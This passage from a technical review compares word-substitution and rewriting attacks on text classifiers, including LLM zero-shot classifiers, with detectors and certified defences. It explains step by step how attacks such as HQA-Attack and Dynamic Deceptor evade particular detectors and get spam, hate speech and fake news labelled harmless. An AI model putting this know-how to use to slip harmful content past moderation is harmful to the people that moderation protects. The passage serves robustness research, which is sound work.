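A random detector with the same limit would catch 10% of the attacked texts and have an F1 of 16.7%. The top-probability detector caught 31.2% of the far-boundary SST-2 texts from TextFooler, about three times as many, and had an F1 of 44.2%. It had caught 64.0% of the ordinary ones. Under the coin-toss comparison, a detector could beat both random guessing and the top-probability detector by flagging every text, since that gives an F1 of 66.7% on balanced data.

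The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked text a more suspicious score than a random unaltered one, so guessing gives 50%. On the same SST-2 texts, the AUC fell from 88.0% to 81.9% for the top probability and from 86.5% to 81.5% for RDE. Both detectors still usually score attacked texts as more suspicious than unaltered ones. Far-boundary attacks hurt detection most in the clearest cases, which a detector can flag with few false alarms.

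### ADDMU and predictions that don't hold steady

ADDMU assumes that a classifier's confidence in an attacked text is fragile even when it is high. It measures this in two ways.

To measure what Yin and colleagues call model uncertainty, ADDMU runs the classifier on the text ten times, randomly switching off 20% of its internal units each time, and calculates how much the class probabilities vary between runs. To measure data uncertainty, it leaves the classifier unchanged and makes 100 copies of the text, hiding a random 10% to 40% of the words in each. The score is one minus the probability of the originally predicted class, averaged over the copies.

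ADDMU converts each score into the share of unaltered texts that score at least as high, then multiplies the two shares. If 5% of unaltered texts have at least the suspicious text's model uncertainty and 2% have at least its data uncertainty, the product is 0.001. The smaller the product, the more likely the text is to have been attacked. For SNLI, Yin and colleagues used 25 copies with fewer hidden words.

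When TextFooler and BAE switched to far-boundary examples on SST-2 and Yelp, ADDMU's F1 changed by no more than about 5 points, and for BAE it rose. Yin and colleagues write that ADDMU keeps more than 90% of its performance. But its F1 on SST-2 fell from 80.0% to 62.9% for TextBugger, an attack that alters characters. On SNLI, it fell from 77.0% to 65.8% for TextFooler and from 61.0% to 48.4% for BAE. SNLI's sentences are short, and hiding random words may leave too little text for the comparison to be meaningful.

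Data uncertainty resembles WDR's test, except that it hides many random words at once instead of each word in turn. Hiding words also seems to help detection apart from ADDMU's way of combining scores. When Yin and colleagues averaged RDE's score over copies with hidden words, its F1 on TextFooler examples far from the decision boundary rose from 44.6% to 71.8% on Yelp and from 79.1% to 90.5% on AG's News. On SST-2, it rose only from 45.0% to 50.2%.

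ADDMU runs the classifier more than 100 times for every text, far more often than UAPAD or FGWS, so it takes more computation. It also had an advantage in the comparison, because Yin and colleagues tuned its settings on 100 attacked texts but used the published settings for FGWS and RDE.

### What this means for UAPAD and WDR

The far-boundary experiments included neither UAPAD, which appeared a year later, nor WDR. Given how UAPAD works, it should be much weaker on texts far from the boundary. In the earlier example, the perturbation lowers the margin by 2.0 logits, so any two-class text that an attack had pushed to 90% confidence would keep its label and go undetected. A larger w would catch more of these texts but also flag more unaltered ones.

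How much UAPAD's performance would drop depends on what the vector measures. If it mainly reflects the margin, UAPAD should do about as badly as the top-probability detector. If attacked texts also react more strongly to any disturbance, as ADDMU's results suggest, the vector may move them further than unaltered texts with the same margin, and UAPAD would still partly distinguish the two.

WDR is less exposed in principle, because if an attack reaches 95% through one powerful substitute, hiding that word can still flip the label. But if the attack relies on several weaker substitutes, hiding any one of them may leave a large margin, so WDR would miss more of these texts.

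### Attacks that see only labels

A hard-label attack receives only the predicted class for each query, so it can't detect whether a swap has lowered the margin unless the label changes. PWWS could not rank words under these conditions.

*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) presents attacks that ask a language model to state its confidence and use the answers to guide the search. In one film review, the probability of the wrong class increased over five different substitutions while the label stayed positive. A hard-label attack could not have detected this increase because it receives only the label.

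Hard-label attacks therefore tend to work backwards. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, describe one that starts with a badly damaged text on the wrong side of the boundary and repairs it:

1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes.
2. Find the original word that would bring the text closest to the original meaning without restoring the right label, and put it back. Repeat until every further restoration would bring back the right label.
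3. For each word that is still changed, look for a synonym that makes the text more similar to the original and keeps the wrong label.

The attack repeats the second and third steps until it reaches its query limit, which was 1,000 in the main experiments. To save queries in the third step, it tests only a few random synonyms and uses their similarity scores to estimate which direction in the embedding space leads to a better word.

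On the thriller review, this would produce the same altered text as the greedy attack. Replacing all four available words lowers the margin by 3.4 logits, from 3.0 to −0.4. Restoring "little" raises it to −0.2, so the label stays negative. Restoring "charming" as well would raise it to 0.6 and make the label positive again, and restoring "clever" or "gripping" instead would raise it further, so the attack restores only "little".

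The next table shows how much of the damage the attack repairs when it targets a CNN. The middle column is for a version that restores original words but then picks any synonym that keeps the wrong label, without looking for a more similar one.

| Dataset | Words changed at the start | Without the search for better synonyms | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 39.2% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
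| AG's News | 43.5% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 32.1% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| Yelp | 38.6% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| IMDb | 31.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Whether the attack succeeds depends on the random replacements at the start, which left the CNN with an accuracy of 0.0% to 1.4% and BERT with 0.1% to 2.8%. With enough random synonyms, almost any text will cross the decision boundary, however far from it the text started. That distance is therefore more likely to affect how many words an attack has to change than whether it can succeed, provided that its constraints allow that many changes.

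Liu and colleagues say that the random replacements move the text across the decision boundary and that both later steps bring it back towards the boundary. The text ends up close to the boundary because the attack tries to make it as similar to the original as possible. Stopping at the first wrong label can't be the cause, since the attack has a wrong label from the start. Gao and colleagues give the same similarity explanation for attacks in general. It fits attacks that work backwards from a misclassified text better than it fits PWWS or TextFooler.

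But Liu and colleagues support this account with word counts and similarity scores, not with probabilities for the finished texts. If the effects of swaps add up, the final margin must be smaller than the amount the weakest remaining substitute adds to it, because otherwise the label would stay wrong after that word was restored. A text with one substitute that shifts the margin by 8 logits could still end several logits past the boundary. UAPAD would then miss it, while WDR would have a good chance of catching it by hiding that one word.

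An attacker who sees only labels can't aim for a probability of 90%. Leaving more of the random substitutes in place would usually keep the text further from the boundary, but it would also change more words, which would make the attack easier for readers to notice as it hides from UAPAD. TextFooler, which can read the probabilities, needed 13 extra queries per text on SST-2 to take the same precaution.

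## The same attacks against different classifiers and text lengths

An attack's success rate also depends on the classifier. When Mozes and colleagues ran PWWS on IMDb reviews, accuracy fell to 1.6% for an LSTM, 10.2% for a CNN and 41.0% for RoBERTa. Lu and colleagues later found a similar gap between BERT and the two smaller classifiers.

The table shows each classifier's accuracy before and after PWWS, and the share of its correct predictions that the attack flipped. The first three rows come from Mozes and colleagues, who used SST-2 sentences as their shorter texts. The last three come from Lu and colleagues, who used AG's News items.

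| Classifier | IMDb, accuracy | IMDb, flipped | Shorter texts, accuracy | Shorter texts, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 83.1% → 1.6% | 98% | 85.2% → 28.6% | 66% |
| CNN | 86.0% → 10.2% | 88% | 84.0% → 28.1% | 67% |
| RoBERTa | 93.4% → 41.0% | 56% | 94.9% → 57.4% | 40% |
| LSTM | 87.4% → 2.4% | 97% | 92.8% → 61.4% | 34% |
| CNN | 88.7% → 2.3% | 97% | 92.0% → 57.2% | 38% |
| BERT | 94.1% → 34.7% | 63% | 94.7% → 71.8% | 24% |

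On any one dataset, the pretrained model holds up best. But the LSTM lost a smaller share of its correct predictions on AG's News than BERT did on IMDb, so a claim that PWWS is strong or BERT is robust means little unless it names the attack, the classifier and the dataset. These classifiers are old, and the figures don't directly measure how vulnerable current models are.

### Why BERT and RoBERTa held up better

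Pretraining may help because it exposes the model to many of the rare substitutes. On IMDb, the random attack harmed RoBERTa much less than the LSTM or the CNN, which supports this explanation. However, RoBERTa could also be less sensitive to ordinary synonyms because it makes better use of the surrounding words.

Larger margins are another possible explanation, but neither study measured how large they were relative to the effect of a swap.

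LocalSearch left BERT with 3.5% accuracy on IMDb, compared with 2.0% for the CNN and 0.9% for the LSTM. On AG's News, it left BERT with 50.2%, slightly below the CNN's 52.1% and the LSTM's 55.3%. If LocalSearch had the same substitutes as PWWS, which is uncertain, the IMDb results suggest that some combination of swaps would have changed BERT's prediction for most reviews, and that PWWS failed to find it.

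A likely reason is that BERT processes each word in the context of the whole text, so PWWS's measurements on the unaltered text become less reliable as other words change. A CNN processes short runs of words, so swaps that are far apart should affect each other less.

Comparisons between studies are much less reliable than comparisons within one. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, PWWS flipped 24% of BERT's correct predictions on AG's News, but Hauser and colleagues reported a success rate of 64.95% for the same attack, model and dataset. The two studies probably used different substitutes.

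### Topics, names and the number of classes

The attacks changed far fewer predictions on AG's News than on IMDb for all three classifiers that Lu and colleagues tested. Ren and colleagues had linked the same pattern to the larger number of classes in AG's News.

In principle, extra classes should make an untargeted attack easier, because any wrong label counts as a success. A news item about the takeover of a software company may be close to both business and technology, and the attack only has to move it across the nearer boundary.

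Newer results also count against the explanation. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) attacked classifiers trained on the ten topics of Yahoo! Answers in *S-GBT*. PWWS reduced a CNN to 6.8% accuracy and a bidirectional LSTM to 12.2%, whereas Ren and colleagues had reduced their Yahoo! classifiers only to between 53% and 58%. On unaltered texts, the newer classifiers were right only 73% to 75% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% for the earlier ones. A classifier that gets a quarter of its texts wrong probably gets many others right by a narrow margin.

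The kind of label may matter more than the number of classes. To change a news item's predicted topic, an attack has to replace enough topic words to outweigh the rest, and many of those words are names. In examples from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, attacks generally replaced proper nouns and abbreviations, as when "Congress" became "Senate". WordNet has few synonyms for names, so PWWS may have no substitutes for the most important words.

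### How length helps and hinders an attack

A longer text gives an attack more words to replace, but each word usually has less influence on the classifier's output. Whether longer texts are easier to attack depends on how quickly that influence shrinks as the text grows.

Suppose an attack may replace 20% of the words, which is 4 words in a 20-word sentence and 64 in a 320-word review. Suppose also that each synonym in the sentence shifts the margin by 1 logit, up or down with equal probability. Four well-chosen swaps lower the margin by 4 logits, while four random swaps shift it by only about 2 in total because some cancel out.

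The review is 16 times as long as the sentence. If each word in the review has one-sixteenth as much influence as a word in the sentence, 64 random swaps shift the margin by about 0.5 logits and 64 well-chosen ones lower it by 4. The extra length would then weaken random swaps but not a good search. If each word instead has a quarter as much influence, random swaps shift the margin by about 2 logits, as in the sentence, but well-chosen ones lower it by 16.

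The random and prioritised attacks from Mozes and colleagues come close to testing this, because both may replace up to 20% of the words. The table shows the share of correct predictions each attack flipped.

| Classifier | Random synonyms, IMDb | Random synonyms, SST-2 | Most damaging synonyms, IMDb | Most damaging synonyms, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22% | 14% | 96% | 43% |
| CNN | 15% | 15% | 84% | 40% |
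| RoBERTa | 7% | 8% | 56% | 27% |

For the CNN and RoBERTa, random synonyms are about equally effective on short and long texts, while well-chosen ones flip twice as many long texts as short ones. This resembles the case where each word keeps a quarter of its influence. Individual words have less influence in long reviews, but the extra swaps more than make up for it. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers were trained separately on each dataset and may start with different margins.

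Long texts gave attacks a much smaller advantage in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues. With WordNet candidates, plain greedy search succeeded only about 4 percentage points more often on Yelp reviews than on short film reviews, even though the Yelp reviews had about five times as many allowed substitutes. Reviewers may state their verdict several times in a long Yelp review, which would leave the attack with more evidence to remove.

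A tight query limit can reverse the effect of length, making long texts harder to attack than short ones. *PivotAttack* allows only 100 queries per text. In one of its comparisons, the success rate was 12.9% on Yelp and 19.0% on Amazon reviews, but 51.5% on short film reviews and 46.4% on SST-2. With 100 queries, an attack can't test even one swap for every word in a long review, so it may never find the swaps that would change the classifier's prediction.

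### Large language models as classifiers

In zero-shot classification, a large language model classifies a text from written instructions, without training on labelled examples. The model may return only the name of a class, which rules out attacks such as PWWS.

*PivotAttack* looks for a small group of words that keep the label from changing. To find them, it changes the other words at random and checks how often the label stays the same. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the label almost always stayed the same as long as "great" and "character" were kept. The attack then replaces the words in that group with neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding space. TextFooler uses the same kind of substitute, but PivotAttack needs only the classifier's labels.

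Its targets included Gemma 3 as a zero-shot classifier and Qwen2.5-1.5B, both zero-shot and after training on the task. The study describes the zero-shot models as highly vulnerable and the trained ones as more robust. Plain synonym swaps therefore still work on at least some small language models.

Evidence from larger models seems at first to show the opposite. Sultana and colleagues tested three attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two 2024 models used as zero-shot classifiers. In PromptAttack, a language model makes edits of fixed kinds, such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases. In Dynamic Deceptor and Static Deceptor, a language model rewrites the message.

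Dynamic Deceptor first asks a model why the target gave its answer. A second model turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the message, and a fourth checks that the meaning is similar enough. If the rewrite fails, the process repeats with feedback, up to eight times. Static Deceptor omits the first two models and gives the rewriting model general instructions. The table shows the success rates, with Llama-3-70B first and GPT-4o second in each cell.

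| Task | PromptAttack | Dynamic Deceptor | Static Deceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 0.0% / 1.0% | 63.5% / 51.5% | 74.0% / 25.3% |
| Spam, second dataset | 0.0% / 0.0% | 61.3% / 47.4% | 75.4% / 44.1% |
| Hate speech | 1.1% / 0.0% | 98.9% / 96.8% | 89.7% / 92.0% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.0% / 75.0% | 60.0% / 75.0% |
| Fake news | 0.0% / 1.2% | 100.0% / 65.5% | 100.0% / 63.1% |

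Sultana and colleagues conclude from PromptAttack's results that minor changes don't easily mislead modern language models. But PromptAttack doesn't search for the most damaging synonyms by testing each one on the classifier. It is closer to the random attack, which flipped only 7% of RoBERTa's correct predictions on IMDb, than to the prioritised attack, which flipped 56%. So its failure doesn't show that a search through synonyms would fail on GPT-4o.

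The rewriting attacks get feedback from the target classifier and can search a far larger range of texts, because no synonym list limits them. However, the classifier's new label may be correct. All the attacked messages were spam, hateful, toxic or false, and the attacker wanted the classifier to label them harmless. A rewriting model could achieve this by removing what made a message hateful, and the only safeguard against that is a similarity score from another model. Some of the spam rewrites scored high even though they kept little of the original message.

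These attacks are also cheap, at about 7 cents per message for Dynamic Deceptor on GPT-4o and 1.5 cents for Static Deceptor. The attacker doesn't need to know which model is the target. When GPT-4o wrote the messages and Llama-3-70B classified them, Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 48% to 93% of them, depending on the task.

Search-guided word swaps have worked on newer models in a related task. Tamber and colleagues edited irrelevant passages and rejected answers until a model scored them above better ones, taking the new words from a masked language model. Without special training, their Qwen3-0.6B reranker failed in 93.8% of cases and their Llama-3.2-3B reward model in 99.3%. The search took an average of 88 steps for the reranker and 49 for the reward model. With 256 candidates per step, that is roughly 22,000 and 12,000 scored texts. Few attackers could send that many queries to a commercial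 service for one message.

None of these studies ran the same synonym attack, with the same candidates and query limit, on both BERT and a model as large as GPT-4o. The available software may be part of the reason. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, and notes that the TextAttack library only covers attacks up to 2021.

Research on detectors also still relies on the older attacks. Zhu and colleagues tested their 2026 detector on PWWS, BAE and two versions of TextFooler, and call word-level attacks the main practical threat. They argue that spell-checkers catch most misspellings and that rewriting sentences rarely succeeds or preserves their meaning. They cite studies from 2019 and 2021 for the claim about rewriting. The success rates of 25% to 100% on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B contradict the claim that rewriting rarely succeeds, but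 not necessarily the claim that it rarely preserves meaning.

### Certified robustness

After-attack accuracy includes every text an attack failed to flip, even if a better search would have flipped it. Certified robustness avoids this problem by bounding the effect of all allowed substitutions at once. If S(x) is the set of altered texts that an attack may produce from x, a classifier f is certifiably robust on x when there is a proof that

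f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

For the thriller review without a synonym for "gripping", adding up the effects of the remaining substitutes showed that they couldn't change the label, whatever order they were applied in. That calculation is a simple example of a certificate, and it doesn't involve trying any attack.

Real classifiers don't simply add up the effects of words, so certification methods calculate a limit that may be higher than the true worst case. A certificate still proves that a text is safe, but a text without one may also be safe unless an attack on it has succeeded.

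S-GBT, the method from Bouri and colleagues, limits how far a classifier's output can move when its input changes. Let δ be the change in the input vectors, M the largest possible slope of each output and T the largest possible curvature, which is how quickly the slope can change. For output i, the bound is

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Suppose the input is a single number that changes by 0.4, and each class score has a slope of at most 2 and a curvature of at most 4. Each score can then change by at most 2 × 0.4 + ½ × 4 × 0.4² = 1.12. The margin between two classes can therefore fall by at most 2.24, so a text with a margin of 3.0 keeps its label.

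The curvature term isn't needed and only loosens the bound. If the slope never exceeds 2, a change of 0.4 can't move the output by more than 0.8. The curvature term would be useful if the first term used the slope at the text itself instead of the largest slope anywhere. Any benefit from S-GBT must therefore come from training, which penalises large values of M and T and so makes the classifier smoother.

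The published results don't measure certified robustness. The paper reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, but this is the CNN's accuracy under a particle swarm attack, counting only texts it had classified correctly before the attack. The training also lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered texts from 72.6% to 63.3%, so the CNN classified about 57% of all texts correctly under attack.

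The best earlier defence scored 67.3% in the same test and 72.8% on unaltered texts. Every earlier defence in the comparison scored lower under attack than on unaltered texts, which is consistent with their attack scores covering all texts. If they do, S-GBT would be behind the best earlier defence rather than 23 points ahead.

Bouri and colleagues derive their bounds only for CNNs and LSTMs. They define a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe's embedding space, up to a maximum of eight. Their test attacks instead took substitutes from WordNet, HowNet and counter-fitted embeddings, and a certificate for one set of synonyms gives no guarantee against words outside it.

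Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, take a different approach that needs only a model's answers, and apply it to ChatGPT-3.5. It builds a new classifier around the model:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and CluCERT keeps only the top ones.
2. CluCERT makes 1,000 versions of the shortened text. In each, it hides a random selection of words and fills the gaps with similar words from WordNet, an embedding space and specialised word lists.
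3. It groups the versions by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 classifies the remaining versions, and the most common label wins.

An attacker who changes a few words affects only the versions in which at least one of those words stays visible. If the shortened text has n words, s of them stay visible and the attacker changes d, the probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

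where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With ten words and three visible, Δ is 0.30 for one changed word and 0.53 for two. Suppose there are two classes and 95% of the versions vote for the right one. One changed word can lower that share to 65% at worst, which is still a majority, but two could lower it to 42%. The certified radius, or the number of changed words the classifier is guaranteed to withstand, is therefore one.

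The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words. RanMASK is an earlier method that hides words without filling the gaps, and GSM8K is a set of mathematics problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG's News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower radius on SST-2 to its short sentences, whose sentiment depends on a few words. Their explanation is consistent with attacks succeeding on short texts under a tight query limit.

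In theory, the radius covers any replacement words, not just synonyms. However, it counts changes to the shortened text, and changing the original could also alter which words CluCERT keeps. The proof also assumes that two texts become identical once CluCERT hides and refills the words that differ. That holds if the refilled words depend only on the visible ones, but CluCERT uses synonyms of the hidden word, and an attacker's substitute may have different synonyms.

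CluCERT also multiplies Δ by a factor of at most 1, which makes the radius larger. Wang and colleagues estimate this factor by assuming that the model's prediction is independent of whether a changed word stays visible. The published radii are therefore better treated as estimates than strict guarantees.

Even a strict guarantee for one to four words would still allow many attacks, since PWWS replaced about 12 words in a typical IMDb review. Wang and colleagues also tested CluCERT on Vicuna, an open language model, against TextBugger, an attack that can misspell words as well as replace them. TextBugger still succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 sentences and 29.8% of AG's News items.

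## FGWS, WDR and UAPAD compared on the same attacks

FGWS, WDR and UAPAD each rely on one feature common in attacked texts, so an attack without that feature should evade that detector. A certificate, by contrast, covers every substitution in a fixed set.

| | FGWS | WDR | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about attacked texts | Substitutes are rarer than the words they replaced | The new label depends on a few replaced words | The text lies close to the decision boundary |
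| Words it changes | Only rare ones | Every word, one at a time | All at once, by adding one vector to their embeddings |
| Data it needs | Word counts from the training set, synonyms, attacked texts for tuning | Attacked texts and their originals | Texts from an unrelated dataset |
| Access to the classifier | Probabilities | Logits | Embeddings and gradients |
| Queries for a text of W words | 2 | W + 1 | 2 |
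| Attack that should escape it | One that uses only common substitutes | One that spreads its effect over many weak substitutes | One that continues until the classifier is confident in the wrong label |

### UAPAD against FGWS

Gao and colleagues compared UAPAD with FGWS on texts that three attacks had altered to fool BERT. Each test had 1,500 attacked and 1,500 unaltered texts, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the easier setting, every attacked text had fooled BERT. The harder setting also included attacked texts that BERT still labeled as it had before the attack.

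| Texts | FGWS, successes only | UAPAD, successes only | FGWS, failures included | UAPAD, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, PWWS | 82.5% | 82.5% | 69.3% | 78.8% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 70.2% | 83.7% | 65.7% | 80.7% |
| SST-2, BERT-Attack | 70.3% | 87.4% | 64.6% | 84.9% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 77.5% | 81.2% | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 74.7% | 84.1% | 62.1% | 78.3% |
| IMDb, BERT-Attack | 74.4% | 83.8% | 58.6% | 79.3% |
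| AG's News, PWWS | 75.0% | 94.4% | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| AG's News, TextFooler | 68.3% | 95.8% | 64.7% | 88.6% |
| AG's News, BERT-Attack | 68.2% | 94.9% | 64.1% | 92.0% |

UAPAD does better in every comparison except on successful PWWS attacks against SST-2, where the two detectors tie. Its lead is largest on AG's News. Gao and colleagues suggest that they could estimate the vector better there because the dataset has more classes.

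Attacked news items may be easy to recognise because the classifier is less confident about them. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, a detector that uses only BERT's top probability reached an F1 of 92.8% on TextFooler's AG's News texts, compared with 73.6% on SST-2. UAPAD's F1 scores against the same attack were 95.6% on AG's News and 83.1% on SST-2. The studies used different texts, so these scores don't show exactly how much UAPAD's perturbation vector adds, but a detector can score highly on AG's News without one.

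Some of UAPAD's published scores are also inconsistent. Against TextFooler on IMDb, it has 84.1% accuracy but an F1 of only 72.6%. On a balanced test set, that accuracy requires an F1 of at least 81.1%, unless the three runs behind the average differed enormously. For a given accuracy, F1 is lowest when every error is a missed attack, which here means catching 68.2% of the attacked texts. In the harder setting, five of the six scores for another detector, RDE, are the same on IMDb as on SST-2, which looks like a copying error. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than its large margins suggest.

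### What failed attacks do to the scores

Including failed attacks lowers FGWS's accuracy by 4 to 16 percentage points and UAPAD's by 3 to 8. FGWS's larger losses are probably due partly to how it works. Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that a review is positive, and an attack lowers this to 60% before running out of substitutes. If FGWS undoes the swaps, the probability returns to 95%. FGWS flags a text only when the probability of the predicted class falls, so it misses the attack. UAPAD can still catch it, because at 60% the review has a margin of only 0.4 logits.

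Failed attacks may not be the only difference between the two settings. For BERT-Attack on IMDb, the published accuracy and F1 imply that FGWS caught about 58% of the attacked texts in the easier setting and 27% in the harder one. Even if FGWS caught none of the failed attacks, they could explain this drop only if more than half of the attacks failed. BERT-Attack usually succeeds much more often than that. Hauser and colleagues measured a 93% success rate on Yelp reviews.

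Whether the harder setting matters depends on what the detector is for. If the detector misses a failed attack, the classifier's answer is still correct, but catching it would help someone who wants to know that the classifier is under attack.

### Why FGWS does better on PWWS

On all three datasets, FGWS is more accurate on PWWS than on the other two attacks. This is probably because FGWS and PWWS both use WordNet, but none of these studies tested FGWS without WordNet.

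FGWS and PWWS both draw synonyms from WordNet, which may help FGWS detect PWWS, but other factors also matter. In the IMDb results from Mozes and colleagues, FGWS did slightly worse on PWWS than on the genetic attack, which doesn't use WordNet but whose substitutes were also rarer.

In Gao and colleagues' results, FGWS has almost the same accuracy on BERT-Attack and TextFooler for all three datasets. Rarity alone doesn't explain this. In Hauser and colleagues' word counts, BERT-Attack's substitutes were far more common than TextFooler's, so BERT-Attack should escape FGWS far more often. The two studies may have used different versions of BERT-Attack. If they didn't, more common substitutes protect an attack less than FGWS's design would suggest.

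### WDR against FGWS

Mosca and colleagues compared WDR with FGWS in 28 tests. WDR's F1 was 9 points higher on average, but the difference varied widely between attacks.

| Attack | Tests | WDR's average lead in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 14 | 0.8 points |
| TextFooler | 4 | 6.8 points |
| IGA | 4 | 7.7 points |
| BAE | 6 | 30.2 points |

All five tests that FGWS won were on texts attacked with PWWS. Yoo, Jang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared FGWS with their own detector, RDE. At the same false positive rate, FGWS caught more attacked texts than RDE in only 5 of 30 tests, all on PWWS.

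Against PWWS on IMDb, with DistilBERT as the victim classifier, WDR caught more of the attacked reviews than FGWS (94.2% versus 82.7%) but also raised more false alarms. The published scores imply that WDR wrongly flagged about 10% of the unaltered reviews and FGWS about 2%. If 1% of reviews were attacks, roughly 28% of FGWS's warnings would be correct, compared with 9% of WDR's, so FGWS would be the more practical detector despite its lower F1.

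Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. Rusert found in 2025 that this was on average easier with FGWS than with WDR or UAPAD, and suggests as a possible explanation that the detectors cover different words.

### RTD-Guard

Zhu and colleagues compared FGWS and WDR at the same false positive rate, alongside their own detector, RTD-Guard. RTD-Guard uses part of Electra, whose training involves two models. One hides about 15% of the words in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives, and the other learns to tell which words are replacements. RTD-Guard uses the second model without any further training:

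1. The model estimates, for each word or word fragment, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious ones.
3. It queries the victim classifier with the original text and with the masked text.
4. It squares the change in the predicted class's probability and flags the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 30 percentage points.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an e-mail scam. The classifier's answer changed from science and technology (97%) to world news (54%). RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", as well as the unaltered word "chief" in the headline, which restored the original answer at 96%. The probability of world news therefore fell by at least 50 points, which gives a score of at least 0.25.

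The next table shows the share of attacked texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%, with BERT as the victim classifier. Each cell gives the results for FGWS, WDR and RTD-Guard, in that order.

| Dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | TextFooler, strict | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 91.0 / 94.2 / 98.1% | 82.4 / 96.5 / 97.5% | 64.1 / 94.1 / 100% | 65.0 / 91.4 / 98.1% |
| IMDb | 88.2 / 92.5 / 98.1% | 84.6 / 97.6 / 98.5% | 72.6 / 98.2 / 96.3% | 62.1 / 95.9 / 98.0% |
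| Yelp | 88.9 / 94.5 / 97.6% | 84.7 / 98.2 / 99.1% | 79.7 / 100 / 100% | 62.4 / 96.6 / 98.9% |

WDR's advantage over FGWS therefore doesn't depend on allowing it more false alarms. Its lead is again smallest on PWWS, at 3 to 6 points, and reaches 26 to 34 points on BAE.

RTD-Guard catches at least 98% of BAE's texts. BAE should be a difficult test because RTD-Guard looks for words that don't fit their context, and BAE chooses substitutes to which BERT gives a high probability in that position. RTD-Guard may do well because the model that makes the replacements in Electra's training also predicts hidden words, much as BAE does. If so, RTD-Guard has an advantage on BAE similar to the one FGWS has on PWWS.

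According to Zhu and colleagues, most suspicious words in unaltered texts are names and other rare words, and masking them seldom changes the label. They compared RTD-Guard, which masks suspicious words, with a detector that masks the words with the largest gradients. As the gradient-based detector masked more words, it increasingly hid the ones that determine an unaltered text's label, which caused false alarms. RTD-Guard's results stayed stable or improved as it masked more words.

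Zhu and colleagues took their attacked texts from the benchmark by Yoo, Jang and colleagues but left out SST-2, the dataset on which other detectors do worst. The median SST-2 text in that benchmark has 16 words, so masking five would hide almost a third of it, possibly including the only word that shows its sentiment. RTD-Guard may therefore score lower on short texts.

### Running times

Two studies measured how long detection takes. The table shows each detector's time divided by the time BERT took to classify the same texts without a detector.

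| Detector | Gao and colleagues, SST-2 | Gao and colleagues, IMDb | Zhu and colleagues, AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAPAD | 1.05 | 1.06 | – |
| FGWS | 1.2 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| RTD-Guard | – | – | 4.0 |
| DISP | 5.6 | 5.7 | – |
| RDE | 22 | 24 | 7.2 |
| WDR | – | – | 43 |

WDR took 384 seconds for 2,444 news items, compared with 8.9 seconds for plain classification. That is 43 times as long, which is close to the 45 queries the query formula gives for the benchmark's median item of 44 words.

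UAPAD adds about 5% to the running time because the classifier can process the original and the perturbed text in parallel. The classifier still does twice the computation, so a busy service would need more hardware.

The two figures for FGWS are harder to reconcile. FGWS also makes two queries, which would account for a ratio of about 2 if the queries ran one after the other. The rest of the time in the slower test was probably spent looking up synonyms and word counts. Gao and colleagues report time on the graphics processor, which may leave out most of that work.

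### The same detector with an F1 of 60% or 86%

Detection scores for FGWS vary just as much. On AG's News texts altered by TextFooler, Gao and colleagues report an F1 of 59.6% and Yin and colleagues report 86.3%. Results from two other studies are consistent with the higher figure. Approximate values in the table are estimates from other published scores.

| Study | Victim classifier | F1 | Attacked texts caught | Unaltered texts flagged |
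|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | BERT, own training | 59.6% | about 47% | about 10% |
| Yin and colleagues | BERT, from TextAttack | 86.3% | 83.0% | 10% |
| Yoo, Jang and colleagues | BERT, from TextAttack | 85.7% | 82.4% | 10% |
| Mosca and colleagues | DistilBERT, from TextAttack | 87.0% | 79.4% | about 3% |

FGWS flagged about 10% of the unaltered texts in the lowest-scoring test and in the two other tests on BERT, so a stricter limit on false alarms can't explain the low score.

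Failed attacks can't explain the whole gap either, even if some were included in the easier setting by mistake. TextFooler succeeded on 81.4% of the news items that Yin and colleagues attacked. If they had included the failed attacks and FGWS had missed them all, FGWS would still have caught about 68% of the attacked texts.

How the researchers paired the texts probably matters little, because Yin and colleagues used different texts for the attacked and unaltered groups, Mosca and colleagues used attacked texts and their originals, and both obtained high scores. The low-scoring study is more unusual in its choice of texts, since Gao and colleagues describe attacking 1,500 texts from the training data. A classifier is usually more confident about texts it was trained on, so TextFooler may have had to replace more words, leaving more replacements for FGWS to undo.

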